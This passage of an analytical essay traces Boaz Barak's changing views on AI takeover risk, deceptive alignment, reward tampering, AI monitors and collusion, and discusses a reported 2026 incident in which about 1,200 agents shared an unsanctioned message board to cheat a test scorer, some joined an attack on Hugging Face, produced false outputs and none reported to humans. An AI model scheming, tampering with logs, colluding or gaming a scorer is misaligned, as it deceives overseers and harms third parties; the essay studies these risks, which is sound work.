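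Kosoy thought they had misapplied chaos theory. Small errors eventually ruin forecasts of a system that keeps returning to the same range of states, as the weather does. But wealth and technology have been growing for a long time and are still far from their physical limits. A planner who can't predict any particular event in 2050 can still prepare for it by acquiring resources and better technology. Barak replied, in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, that one can separate the long-run trend from the noise around it, and that a simple rule captures the trend about as well as anything can. He said complicated rules are more sensitive to noise, citing theorems on the subject. Kosoy doubted that those theorems applied unless he made his claim more rigorous. I think Kosoy had the stronger argument, because someone still has to work out which technologies to develop, and that is the kind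 of problem at which Barak expected AI to excel.

Kosoy also asked whether they really thought there was no such thing as business acumen, charisma or military genius. Barak said these talents exist but depend on the situation. He pointed out that Steve Jobs made Apple the largest company in the world but failed at NeXT, and that Abraham Lincoln might not have handled the Cold War as well as he handled the Civil War. Kosoy replied that the same is true of a mathematician who proves one brilliant theorem and gets nowhere with the next, and that a big enough gap in talent still produces lopsided results.

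Barak and Edelman were also sceptical that greater intelligence would make an AI much more persuasive. They said that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog knows how little a big advantage in intelligence can help. One commenter replied that a person is clearly better at getting the bone than another dog is.

### How companies would train AI

Barak and Edelman's other arguments concern how companies build AI. They assumed that developers would keep using the method behind the previous decade's successes, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to improve its score on a huge amount of data.

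Barak and Edelman used scaling laws to answer the old worry that an AI will rewrite its own code, become more intelligent and repeat this without limit. Scaling laws are regular relationships researchers have found between a model's performance and the data and computing power used to train it. If a given amount of hardware can support only so much performance, better code will eventually stop helping and the AI will need more chips.

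Christiano didn't think this changed much. He guessed that each doubling of research effort cuts the computing power needed for a given result to a quarter. If AIs do the research, those savings let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and these find further savings. Growth could be explosive until new ideas became much harder to find. Another commenter, Lawrence Chan, said a model's average error can fall smoothly while new abilities appear suddenly. Barak agreed that sudden jumps sometimes happen, but noted that the charts usually show model size on a logarithmic scale, so each improvement takes a large increase in size. Chan accepted that this makes many jumps look more sudden than they are. Barak added that the essay's claim was about what better software could do without more computing power or data, and admitted that the claim wasn't certain.

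Reinforcement learning also gets harder over long periods because the AI has fewer successes to learn from. If an AI gets a reward only for completing a whole task, and has a 90 percent chance at each step of avoiding a dead end, it will succeed in about 35 percent of attempts at a 10-step task ($0.9^{10}$), but only about one in 38,000 attempts at a 100-step task ($0.9^{100}$). A chess program can play that many games and return to any position to try a different move, but nobody can run a company that many times.

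But the size of this obstacle depends heavily on how good the AI is to begin with. If it avoids a dead end 99 percent of the time at each step, it will complete the 100-step task in about 37 percent of attempts. An AI that has already learned to handle individual steps, perhaps by imitating people, can therefore learn from much longer tasks. Trainers can also reward partial progress.

Barak and Edelman concluded that developers would build powerful AIs by training them on short tasks, such as predicting the next word of a text. They didn't think that experience after training would change such an AI very much. They estimated that a worker reads or hears about two million tokens a year, whereas a future AI might train on a trillion. (They equated this to five million years of work, but their figures give about 500,000.)

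They also argued that an AI won't reliably acquire a long-term goal from short-term training unless the goal is connected to its score. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict one token at a time in text that people had written. When it generates a long text, it could write "blah" over and over. The first few would be terrible predictions, but after about ten, its predictions would be almost perfect. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training never rewarded it for accepting a bad result now to get better ones later. Similarly, an AI programmer that gets a separate reward for each task has no reason to write a faulty test today so that its code will pass more easily tomorrow.

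Finally, Barak and Edelman argued that even if someone builds a powerful AI with long-term goals, engineers might be able to extract equally useful parts that have only short-term goals. As an example, they noted that ideas from AlphaZero had improved Stockfish, a chess engine with many rules written by hand. They also hoped that a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simpler checker, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Christiano said that nobody knew how to do the extraction even in principle and that Stockfish wasn't a convincing example. Edelman agreed that it would probably be extremely hard. Barak called it an open question and thought the main problem might instead be stopping an AI trained for short-term goals from accidentally developing a long-term one.

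Barak sometimes made stronger claims in the comments than he was prepared to defend. He suggested to Christiano that the current way of training AI was "almost in direct contradiction to long-term goals". Someone then asked whether he was predicting that AIs in, say, 2026 would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods, and offered to bet on it. Barak answered that such an AI would consist of parts that each make progress people can understand. He gave the example of a self-driving car, which could get from New York to Los Angeles by driving from one point to the next. Its makers would not train it by repeatedly sending it out and rewarding it only if it reached Los Angeles. The commenter replied that this sounded very different from the earlier claim. It was different, because an AI could work unsupervised for days without contradicting what Barak said about the car.

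### An AI that behaves well to protect its goal

Christiano agreed that AI would be relatively better at short-term work, and he too was sceptical that an AI would outwit everyone through elaborate strategy. He put the chance of AI takeover at only 10 to 20 percent. But he thought Barak and Edelman had considered only one way AIs could end up with long-term goals, in which people want AIs that plan far ahead and train them to do so, and he described two others.

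The more important one is now usually called deceptive alignment. Suppose that during training an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal, such as controlling as much computing power as possible. If it understands its situation, it will realise that a low score will lead to changes in its parameters that may remove the goal. So it does the assigned task as well as it can. Training responds only to the score, and because the score is excellent, nothing removes the goal. Later, when the AI can pursue the goal safely, it may stop cooperating.

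This objection is a serious problem for Barak and Edelman because it meets their own requirement that a long-term goal be connected to the training score. Almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to score well. The AI only has to see that misbehaving now would be a mistake, which doesn't require it to be better than people at planning years ahead. Christiano gave a 25 percent chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

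Edelman called the idea "speculative but a priori plausible", and thought most predictions about what training would produce were probably wrong. He argued that an AI that wants a good score only for the sake of something else has to work out each time how to get one, while an AI that simply wants to do the task can improve through millions of rounds of training. He expected the second AI to score higher, so training should favour it. He also suggested that if an AI keeps its goals in a separate part from its planning, engineers might find a way to discourage long-term goals there. Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, asked what that would involve and whether Edelman meant a part that engineers design or one that develops by itself.

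Edelman's most important reply was that deceptive alignment would have to happen "extremely consistently". If training produced deceptive AIs only some of the time, people would still have equally powerful, honest AIs with short-term goals, so the claim that only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful would be false.

He was right about that claim, but Christiano's answer shows that people could lose control even if the claim is false, because they may be unable to tell honest AIs from deceptive ones. Suppose a company uses a hundred AIs to guard its computers, and ten of them would help a rogue AI if they got the chance. The other ninety are honest and just as capable, but they do little to protect the company if nobody knows which ten to remove. Barak and Edelman were counting on short-term AIs to make up for humanity's disadvantages, so their argument depended on people being able to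 trust those AIs.

Christiano also described another way an AI could acquire long-term goals. A company that wants an AI to write good code gets better results by running the code and measuring what happens than by reading it. This rewards the AI for anything that makes the measurements look good, including tampering with logs or faking user reports. Weeks later the company notices and trains the AI not to do it again. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people will later discover. In the second case it has to think about what people will discover weeks or months from now, which gives it a long-term goal the company never intended. Christiano's wild guess was a 40 percent chance that tampering would become a significant problem under existing methods.

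Barak thought companies would avoid this by giving different AIs different jobs. One would write code and another would test it, and each would have a clear measure of success. Christiano agreed that they probably would, but compared it to people who know nothing about software supervising a team of senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good today. The supervisors have to decide which engineer is right. Christiano was fairly optimistic that a system like this could work beyond human level, but thought it was unclear how far.

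Edelman objected that, for this to happen, companies would have to ignore the danger even though tampering would hurt their own profits. He compared a misaligned AI to a dishonest employee, whom firms try to avoid, and contrasted it with carbon emissions, which harm almost entirely other people. Another commenter expected companies to train away the visible symptoms and leave the cause alone, as doctors do when they overuse antibiotics. The two disagreed mainly about who would bear the damage. Edelman's optimism is reasonable if a misaligned AI noticeably harms its owner early on, but the owner has little reason to look for a problem if the AI works well for years before it does any harm.

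In an exchange with Edelman in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Sam Marks described a hard-to-classify case in which an AI learns to write long-term business plans by imitating human ones. Its only goal would be a high score on the current plan, so it wouldn't plot to take over. But if its plans succeeded and it gained enough power, it might suddenly be able to seize the computers that calculate its score. Edelman asked why this was more likely than a takeover by people with equally good AI. Marks said he would call that misuse and expected it to need different solutions. Edelman thought some solutions might work for both, including coordination and mutually assured destruction, as long as the AI wasn't significantly more capable than its human opponents.

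Christiano also tried to find out how confident Barak was. Christiano said he would agree with a 75 percent chance that none of this would be a problem, thought 90 percent was too high but plausible, and found 99 percent hard to defend. Barak replied that he didn't like to assign probabilities to such events and wasn't sure that 75 and 90 percent were meaningfully different. So we have no estimate from him in 2022 to compare with his later statements about the likelihood of takeover.

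### Locks before values

Barak told Christiano that he thought massive harm from malicious people using AI was more likely than a takeover by AI systems with long-term plans.

Barak's doubts about AI takeover affected which remedies he preferred. Barak and Edelman listed three ways to deal with bad actors: prevent them from doing harm, deter them with punishment, or teach them better values. They thought safety researchers focused too much on the third, which corresponds to alignment, because those researchers assumed that a powerful AI would defeat any other defence. Barak and Edelman wanted more work on prevention, particularly software mathematically proved to be secure. Such software would help against human hackers even if no AI ever tried to take over, and better AI programmers would make it cheaper to produce.

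Kosoy pointed out that a security proof holds only if its assumptions do, so an attacker could exploit a hardware flaw to get past software that had been proved secure. Kosoy added that nobody knows how to write such a proof for defences against biological attack. Barak replied that he wasn't relying on proofs. He expected attackers and defenders to keep racing to find flaws, with AI helping both. Christiano thought defenders might well win in computer security, but he noted that the world already spent between a hundred and a thousand times as much on it as on alignment. He also thought alignment failures would probably do more damage. Barak said he supported alignment research too. He liked to ask how far ahead an AI plans because that seemed easier to define than human values.

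### Barak's posts in 2023

In April 2023, Barak gave a three-hour lecture on AI safety in his deep learning course and then wrote up some of his views in *Thoughts on AI safety*. He listed many dangers, from self-driving car crashes and unfair bail decisions to job losses, concentration of power, misuse and human extinction. He expected AI to resemble earlier technological revolutions, which did more good than harm in the long run, though the benefits weren't always shared fairly.

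Although Barak had ranked misuse above takeover, he was fairly relaxed about it. He wrote that AI often helps defenders as much as attackers, and gave an example from his own teaching. He used to have to compare every pair of assignments by hand to check for copying. Now ChatGPT could do it, and he could include ChatGPT's own answer in the comparison to catch students who had used it to cheat. He conceded that AI might give attackers the advantage in some cases, such as learning to build a bomb, but he wasn't convinced that it would increase access to dangerous information more than the Internet had.

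Barak discussed two ways of picturing a superhuman AI. One is a genie that grants a wish literally and ruins the person who wished. The genie comparison fits if most of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, because such training pushes a system to maximise a reward by any available means. Barak thought very little of it did. A model like ChatGPT first learns to predict an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then goes through a much shorter stage that uses people's ratings to make it a helpful assistant. For a similar model, Anthropic had used about 100 billion tokens in pretraining and only about 100,000 human ratings.

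The other picture is of AI as an alien with a jumble of motives, which might treat us as early modern humans treated the Neanderthals. Barak said this was misleading because a pretrained model is "an imitation of all of humanity" rather than an individual, and people can make many different assistants from it. Some will be hostile, but the others will have the same underlying intelligence.

He also developed the idea that checking is easier than creating, using a rule he had heard from the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Let $G$ be the time you need to do a task yourself, $V$ the time you need to check an AI's answer, and $p$ the chance that the answer is right. If you check every answer and do the task yourself when the answer is wrong, you spend $V + (1-p)G$ on average, which is less than $G$ when $V < pG$. For example, if a report takes you an hour to write and the AI gets it right half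 the time, using the AI saves time on average if you can check its work in under 30 minutes.

Kolter's rule assumes that the check catches every mistake. Barak admitted that nobody had a practical method for making the chance of error as small as they liked just by checking for longer. He thought such a method might be crucial against an AI or person trying to get a wrong answer past the checker. Christiano's objections had been about that kind of AI.

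In another post that year, Barak made his argument about pretraining more precise by proposing to measure a language model's intelligence in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. He meant the measure only for comparing models of the same general design, much as dollars measure wealth reasonably well within one country at one time. Pretraining involved a trillion or more small adjustments to a model, while the later stage involved fewer than a million. By this measure, more than 99.9 percent of a model's intelligence came from pretraining.

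Barak compared the pretrained model to a forklift, which is very strong but goes nowhere without a driver. Later training and the user's instructions supply the driver. He thought engineers therefore needed to align only the driver, which could be much smaller and simpler than the forklift. A hostile driver would have no automatic advantage, because everyone else could have the same forklift. He didn't think this made alignment easy, since a forklift going a thousand miles an hour can kill you even if nobody intends it to.

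Barak's argument depends on two conditions that could change. The first is that companies keep doing nearly all their training on prediction, because a long period of reinforcement learning could build goals into the same parameters that hold the intelligence. The second is that the strongest models are widely available. If one company kept a far better model to itself, whoever controlled that model, whether a person or a hostile AI, would have a tool that nobody else could match.

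Barak considered what might happen once models ran out of human text and learned from their own output, as AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself. A model might write scientific papers, review them, revise them and train on the best ones, and so work through the scientific literature of 2024, then 2025 and so on. He wasn't certain this would be safe, because a model that influences its own training could start a feedback loop. But he saw no inherent reason why such a model couldn't become arbitrarily intelligent without having goals.

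## What Barak kept, dropped and added at OpenAI

Barak posted nothing on LessWrong between August 2023 and January 2025, a period that includes his first year at OpenAI. When he resumed posting, he expected very capable AI much sooner than before. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) predicted that AI would reach "AGI level" in its technical abilities within two to four years. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In November 2022, he and Edelman had expected AI to surpass people at many technical tasks within "the next few decades".

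The two forecasts don't describe quite the same milestone, and Barak didn't define "AGI level". But the new forecast is so much shorter that the difference in wording can't explain the change. (He still thought the effects on the economy and society would take significantly longer.) His LessWrong posts don't show whether he changed his mind in 2023, when anyone could try ChatGPT and GPT-4, or in 2024, when he was working at OpenAI.

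### Rules, juries and alarms

Barak left hedges out of his six thoughts to make them easier to read, so their blunt wording doesn't reliably show how sure he was. He first argued that AI safety would not take care of itself. He thought markets and institutions would adapt too slowly, even though companies have more reason to make AI safe as they use it for more important work. Airlines took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by about 99%, and he didn't think AI developers had that long.

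He also rejected the plan of building an AI that excels at research and having it solve alignment before releasing powerful AI. He expected people to use AI agents widely, including for dangerous work, before a superhuman safety researcher existed. He thought safety would take many layers of engineering rather than one brilliant idea. Good ideas can also take decades to spread. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a common cryptographic function, had weaknesses, yet many systems still relied on it in 2020.

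His main addition in this essay was a definition of alignment. He wanted an AI to comply with a written specification rather than love humanity. The AI would follow the specification exactly where it is clear. Elsewhere, it would follow the spirit of the rules in a way that ordinary people would find reasonable, much as courts rely on juries. It would use general moral principles only to fill gaps. The logician Kurt Gödel claimed to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would allow a dictatorship. Barak wanted an AI that could notice such a contradiction but would be reasonable enough not to act on it.

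Barak acknowledged that an AI built on his approach would not break a rule even for a good reason. It would not act like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, or John Brown, who took up arms against slavery when abolitionists were a minority. Barak accepted this because people would still write the rules and decide when to break them. OpenAI publishes a specification for its models' behaviour, which Barak has called "our Model Spec" on LessWrong.

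Five months later, in *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak (2025) wrote that he believed researchers could build AIs that follow the words and intent of instructions and report faithfully on what they do and observe. He didn't defend this belief there, but he connected it to his view that researchers must learn to train models on tasks too hard for people to supervise before they can build superhuman AI. Following instructions in very complex settings, he argued, is one of those tasks. If researchers never learn how to do this training, he argued, AI will be less capable and so less dangerous.

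The weak point in this argument is that the two problems may have different solutions. A program can check every line of a mathematical proof, so a model can practise writing proofs that its trainers could not write, but no comparable program can check whether a model has told its user everything it did.

Barak's old preference for locks over values also changed slightly. In January 2025, he ranked detection above prevention, repeating a former colleague's remark that alarms keep burglars away better than locks do. Detection is useful against attackers who keep trying, because each attempt is another chance to catch them. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests, but each attempt has a 5 percent chance of getting past the refusal. Someone who tries 50 times has a 92 percent chance of getting an answer. If a monitoring system is also running and has a 5 percent chance of flagging each request,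 the same person has a 92 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

### Surviving a hostile superintelligence

A written specification does not protect people if its author is malicious. Barak conceded that someone could tell a superintelligence to do as much harm as possible, but argued that humanity could survive even that.

Barak used North Korea to illustrate that the damage an enemy can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its present weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. Barak applied this to AI by treating computing power as a rough measure of intelligence. Some of the world's computing power will go to attackers, some to defenders and the rest to ordinary business. Greater intelligence makes both sides more effective, so he expected the present balance to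 hold as long as defenders have far more computing power than attackers.

Barak claims that defenders can always offset an attack with a finite multiple of the computing power behind it, though that multiple may change as AI improves. People stay safe while the computing power behind defence exceeds that multiple. He added that one huge attack is harder to carry out than many small ones that kill as many people. He also thought that more intelligence would often have helped the victims most, as at Pearl Harbor and on September 11. He therefore rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that at some level of technology civilisation faces devastation by default. Barak expected aligned AIs to discover dangerous inventions first and give people time to prepare.

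Suppose defenders have 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and a hostile AI has 1 percent. People are safe if $k$ is below 20. But if a quarter of the defending AIs turn out to be on the hostile AI's side, the defenders have 15 percent left and the attackers have 6 percent, so people are safe only if $k$ is below 2.5. That many defending AIs could easily turn out to be hostile, because AIs trained in the same way may go wrong in the same way, and a company may run a huge number of copies of one model. Barak's argument works only if people can trust nearly all the defending AIs, and Christiano had questioned in 2022 whether they could.

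The argument also requires several superintelligences of similar strength. Barak said that if there were only one and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed".

The value of $k$ also differs between weapons. Defenders can send a software fix to a billion devices overnight, but a vaccine has to be manufactured and administered. One reader replied to Barak that the number of people a single malicious person can kill has risen throughout history. Barak had pointed to how quickly governments imposed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, but those restrictions did not stop the virus from spreading worldwide.

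Barak noted in September 2025 that a hostile group had already taken over North Korea and that other countries were unwilling to risk nuclear war to remove it. Humanity could survive alongside a hostile AI in the same way, but it would be abandoning the people already living under that AI.

Barak still held this view in July 2026 but stated it more carefully. He wrote that defenders can gain the advantage in "many settings" if intelligence grows with computing power and good actors have most of that power and use it wisely. He thought AI would probably help defenders more than attackers in computer security, but he had "less of a clear sense" about biological weapons. He had been fairly relaxed about misuse in 2023, but he now wanted to restrict the information models provide about such weapons to allow time for better defences, such as early detection of viruses and checks on orders for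 synthetic DNA.

### One chance or many

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its central story, a fictional AI called Sable develops its own goals during training, escapes and kills everyone. Barak (2025), in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, praised the book's honesty but thought it drew too sharp a line between harmless AI and lethal AI. He expected abilities to grow continuously, so that if alignment was failing, people would see increasingly large accidents long before one could kill everybody. He added in the comments that humanity was still perfectly capable of wasting all its chances.

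Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered part of this in an online supplement to the book. They imagined testing whether a colleague, Bob, would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a town. He behaves well, but the townspeople can still throw him out, so you learn little about what he would do with an army. Barak replied that there would be many generations of Bobs, and that they would do real jobs. A Bob would become an intern, then a manager, then perhaps the actual mayor. For the plot to succeed, Barak argued, all these Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else.

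A commenter whom Barak addressed as Ryan described how this could happen. In Ryan's example, AIs can reliably hide their intentions from capability level 60 but can't take over until level 90. Researchers would catch only the AIs below 60, the worst liars, and would have to hope that what they learned from them applied at 90. Barak agreed that scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goal while appearing to do its task, was among the hardest things to study. He still expected useful lessons, though one might be that the problem gets worse as models improve.

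One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming disagreed with him more directly in a comment. The co-author expected observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models become better at recognising tests and companies train them not to misbehave, and said this would look like progress. Another reader pointed out that each new chance to succeed also carries a risk of failure, and that these risks add up. If each new generation of AI has a 2 percent chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of one within the next twenty generations is about a third.

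Kokotajlo, who had argued with Aaronson in 2022, agreed that progress would be continuous but thought it would be fast. He didn't expect even one incident in which an AI schemed against the company that made it, took over a data centre and got caught before going further. He said that if he did expect such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would agree that people would have several opportunities to learn.

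Kokotajlo also asked Barak about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo's team in which each AI helps build the next until one of them secretly makes its successor even less trustworthy. Barak thought its dates were too early and expected many companies to release models in small steps. In July 2026, he called it much more realistic than the story of Sable and said it could not be "fully" ruled out yet, though he had come to consider it less likely. This doesn't show that he moved towards believing in a takeover, because he had refused to give probabilities in 2022 and never called a takeover impossible.

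His views on self-improvement did change. In September 2025, he defined the dangerous kind as a process in which each model can train a more intelligent successor with only a fraction of the computing power used to train it. If that fraction is one half and the first model took eight months to train, the next takes four months, then two, and the whole series fits into 16 months. Barak saw no sign of this at the time. He thought, much as in 2022, that progress depended on hardware, and that AI's help would only keep the existing trend going. By early 2026, he thought the trend might be bending upward as developers began using AI to speed up their own work.

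### From reassurance to a possible pause

On January 1, 2026, Barak told young LessWrong readers in *You will be OK* (Barak, 2026) that they would probably be fine. He predicted that AI would most likely improve most people's lives about as much as all the changes since pre-industrial times had. He added a note the same day saying that he couldn't guarantee this and wouldn't trust anyone who did.

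Several readers were more worried about their careers. One commenter on *You will be OK* said they could no longer tell students that being clever and caring would be enough, and that they would avoid entry-level software jobs. In *AI is a meteor, don't be a dinosaur*, published in May, Barak (2026) urged people to adapt to AI economically. A critic summed up his message as "The stuff I'm happily trying to build will kill most of you!" Barak replied that the meteor was a metaphor. He had written the post after finding that many Harvard students weren't using AI coding agents. The two posts differ in tone but are compatible, because his January prediction was for people who looked after themselves and didn't panic.

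Barak (2026) was less cheerful in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, which he published in March, between these posts. He wrote that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not quickly enough for the work people were giving them. They were still sometimes dishonest, and they still cheated to get higher scores. He thought the worst news was that society wasn't preparing at all. He called this perhaps the best argument for pausing AI development, but he said a pause was neither feasible nor practical and doubted that governments would use the time well.

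Four months later, he took the idea of a pause more seriously. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) listed six activities that people might want to pause, from training larger models to running the existing ones. He thought the best reason for a pause was to let safety research catch up. He still saw serious problems. A company might disguise training as ordinary use of a model, and inspectors with enough access to prevent this could become dangerously powerful. A pause might also protect the leading companies from competition. But he wanted research on ways to verify a pause, and said a verified pause should "certainly" be among the options.

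This is a small change. Barak did not endorse a pause, and a policy that is impractical today can still be worth preparing for. He was at OpenAI on both dates, so joining the company can't explain the change.

### Which danger comes first

Barak's July 2026 essay no longer ranks malicious people above AI as a danger. He guessed that if AI turns out badly, the cause will most likely be a "hot mess" of many smaller failures, none of them fatal alone. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, terrorists use it in an attack, and a frightened government stops general access to new models. Companies and armies keep the best systems to themselves. Then the United States and China race each other in secret until one of them strikes first.

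He worried particularly about small groups gaining too much power. His preference for obedient AI creates a problem here, because officials who disobey help restrain a government. A tax agency staffed by obedient AI would not leak documents or resign if a president ordered it to go after his opponents. Anthropic tries to train its models to refuse such orders. Barak thought people should not depend on this, because a model in a secret facility often can't tell whether it is taking part in a power grab. He also did not want an AI version of Edward Snowden deciding which secrets to publish. He would rather give strong AI monitors to the courts, the legislature, the press and ordinary citizens. AI monitors can read far more than human inspectors, and people can erase the monitors' memories afterwards, which makes it safer to show them classified files.

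Barak partly acknowledged a gap in the proposal when he wrote that legislatures and courts were adopting AI more slowly than the executive. The officials who most need monitoring may therefore be the ones who decide whether the monitors can see anything.

Harvard asks students who want to take Barak's fall 2026 course to read this essay and *All Watched Over*, which he published three days later. The title *All Watched Over* comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan that imagined people and nature under the care of "machines of loving grace".

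### Failures that stay near the task

Barak's most important new idea since joining OpenAI is *bounded misalignment*. He argued that when a current model fails at a task, the failure is still related to the task. The model might follow an instruction literally but miss its point, or it might break a rule any user would have wanted it to respect because it is too focused on finishing. Barak didn't think models generally pretended to do one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. He called this an impression, didn't define bounded misalignment precisely, and said the pattern might not hold as models improve.

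He had reason to care about the distinction because AI companies increasingly use models to monitor other models. If five monitors each miss a violation 30 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five miss it is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the monitors are secretly cooperating with the model they watch, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5 percent, no matter how many monitors are added.

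Barak argues that bounded misalignment keeps the second kind of failure rare, because a model told to do a task and a model told to report on how the first one did it will each try to follow its instructions, even if they are copies. He told commenters that he would never ask one twin to supervise the other's exam, but that AI companies regularly do the equivalent with models and it works. Bounded misalignment also lets companies use their strongest models as monitors. If they had to suspect those models of scheming, they would have to rely on weaker ones that are easier to fool.

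In March, Barak had called the absence of much scheming or collusion "perhaps the most important piece of good news on AI safety". He said that people could no longer supervise everything models did, but that alignment had kept improving because models could help. This partly answers Christiano's 2022 objection that people might be unable to tell honest AIs from deceptive ones. Barak based this argument on how today's models behave, whereas in 2022 he had argued mostly from how companies train them.

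He also used a mathematical result to argue that capable models don't automatically scheme. An OpenAI model had refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, and a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages. Barak concluded that the model could clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans", yet he saw no sign of scheming in current models.

This is less of a reversal than it looks. In 2022, Barak suggested that the usual way of training AI was almost in contradiction to long-term goals, but he reserved "long-term" for strategies that nobody can judge in advance. A proof doesn't fit that definition, because mathematicians can check it as soon as they have it, however long it took to find. The result shows that AI can plan a lot of work towards a fixed target, but not that it would be better than people at running a company or a country for ten years, which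 was the ability Barak and Edelman had doubted.

One commenter thought Barak had based his distinction on the wrong thing. An AI told to maximise profits might seize power to increase them, a catastrophic failure that stays close to the task. Conversely, an AI that cared only about its training reward might do the task obediently without any interest in it. Barak replied that he wanted a concept people could use to judge when models could serve as monitors. He said he would worry if models showed the same lasting goals whether they were doing a task or monitoring one, or if companies replaced their many separate agents with a single entity that shares all its information.

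Barak also thought bounded misalignment could do great harm when AI helps to build its successors. He expected misalignment to grow or shrink over time, since it was unlikely to stay exactly level. After twenty generations, a 10 percent decrease per generation would leave about an eighth of the original misalignment, while a 10 percent increase would make it nearly seven times as large. Barak was optimistic that developers could make misalignment shrink with enough effort and investment, without new discoveries.

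### Twelve hundred agents

Barak published the essay on July 13, 2026. That week, a large number of OpenAI's agents were working together in a way that his idea of bounded misalignment gives no reason to expect. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had put each in a separate environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two colleagues from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in records that OpenAI let them see. About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

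The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. Judged by its aim, this was bounded misalignment. The agents were trying to pass the test and were far too willing to break rules to do it, almost exactly the kind of failure Barak had described.

But the agents also colluded on a large scale, although Barak had treated bounded misalignment as a reason to expect little collusion. Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own instructions would have had no reason to do. The incident shows that agents can work together even when a failure stays close to their task. It also comes close to the second development that Barak said would worry him, because the agents built their own way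 to share information although OpenAI had kept them apart.

None of this directly refutes his claim about monitors, because the agents that worked together all had tasks to complete and nobody had asked them to watch one another. According to MINT Research's *Inside the 1,200-agent operation that attacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI said the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, they would have worked as Barak hoped. But OpenAI was judging its own system after the fact, and the outside investigators did not assess its safeguards.

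The investigators provide a less encouraging example of models monitoring models. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the huge number of records. MINT Research reports that the model left out evidence, was too confident and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that the model had lied. Greenblatt estimated that the same model had also accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity in the attack. These errors don't prove collusion, since an honest but careless reader could have made them, but they suggest that a monitor can share the blind spots of the model it watches. If so, extra copies add less protection than the calculation with five independent monitors implies.

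The agents also fell well short of the standard of faithful reporting that Barak set in 2025. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. More than 7 percent of the records contained false outputs that agents deliberately produced, though those the investigators saw were small tests and easy to notice.

Barak did respond to a related challenge in the discussion of his July essay, when a reader asked how his argument fitted with a METR report of one AI telling another to hide evidence of misalignment. Barak said he had never claimed that misalignment didn't exist. He took it as a good sign that people had detected such cases, and said monitors could detect them because there was no "widespread collusion". He was probably talking about different incidents, since Greenblatt and his colleagues did not evaluate OpenAI's safety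 practices. His reply doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack well. Collusion was widespread among the agents involved, and MINT Research attributes the end of the attack to causes other than detection. Many of the agents suddenly stopped, probably because something outside shut them down, and Hugging Face then locked out the rest.

OpenAI promised to train its models to stop and ask for help when a task is broken or impossible. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* says OpenAI is treating symptoms and calling it a reduction in misalignment. It also notes that during training the models had communicated and probed their surroundings more and more often, and had not hidden it very well. This criticism is similar to the warning from Barak's co-author a year earlier that training can remove the behaviour people have noticed and leave its cause in place.

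Yet the incident is also some of the best evidence for Barak's other prediction, that people would see serious failures before a fatal one. Kokotajlo had not expected companies to catch an AI that had schemed against them and taken over a data centre. The July agents fell short of that description, since they were mostly trying to beat a scorer, but they did break into another company, and the wider incident also compromised OpenAI's own systems. The failure was visible and people survived to study it, though they may not learn enough from it. OpenAI had already missed an earlier opportunity to learn, since agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

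In September, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Barak had made a milder point in March, saying that alignment wasn't improving fast enough. Barak's course still assigned the July essay that autumn, and Harvard listed Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had worked with Greenblatt and investigated the agents, as a speaker in the course on December 3.

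### Six claims from 2022

| Barak's claim in November 2022 | What happened to it | His later position |
|---|---|---|
| AI will surpass people in many technical and creative fields over the next few decades | Revised | "AGI level" abilities within two to four years of January 2025 |
| Extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans, so AI will have little advantage as a long-term leader | Not revisited | He accepts that AI can carry out long plans in mathematics, but has not returned to business or politics |
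| Training on short tasks won't reliably give an AI long-term goals of its own | Revised | Current models rarely scheme, but this could change and people must keep checking |
| Limited hardware will restrain self-improvement | Repeated in 2025, revised in 2026 | AI may already be speeding up its own development, and misalignment could grow in the process |
| People with trustworthy AIs can hold off a hostile AI | Repeated | True if the defenders have much more computing power and use it wisely |
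| Malicious people are more likely than AI to cause massive harm | Revised | A mixture of smaller failures is the likeliest way for things to go badly, and concentrated power is a particular worry |

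## Other theorists inside labs and theorists who stayed outside

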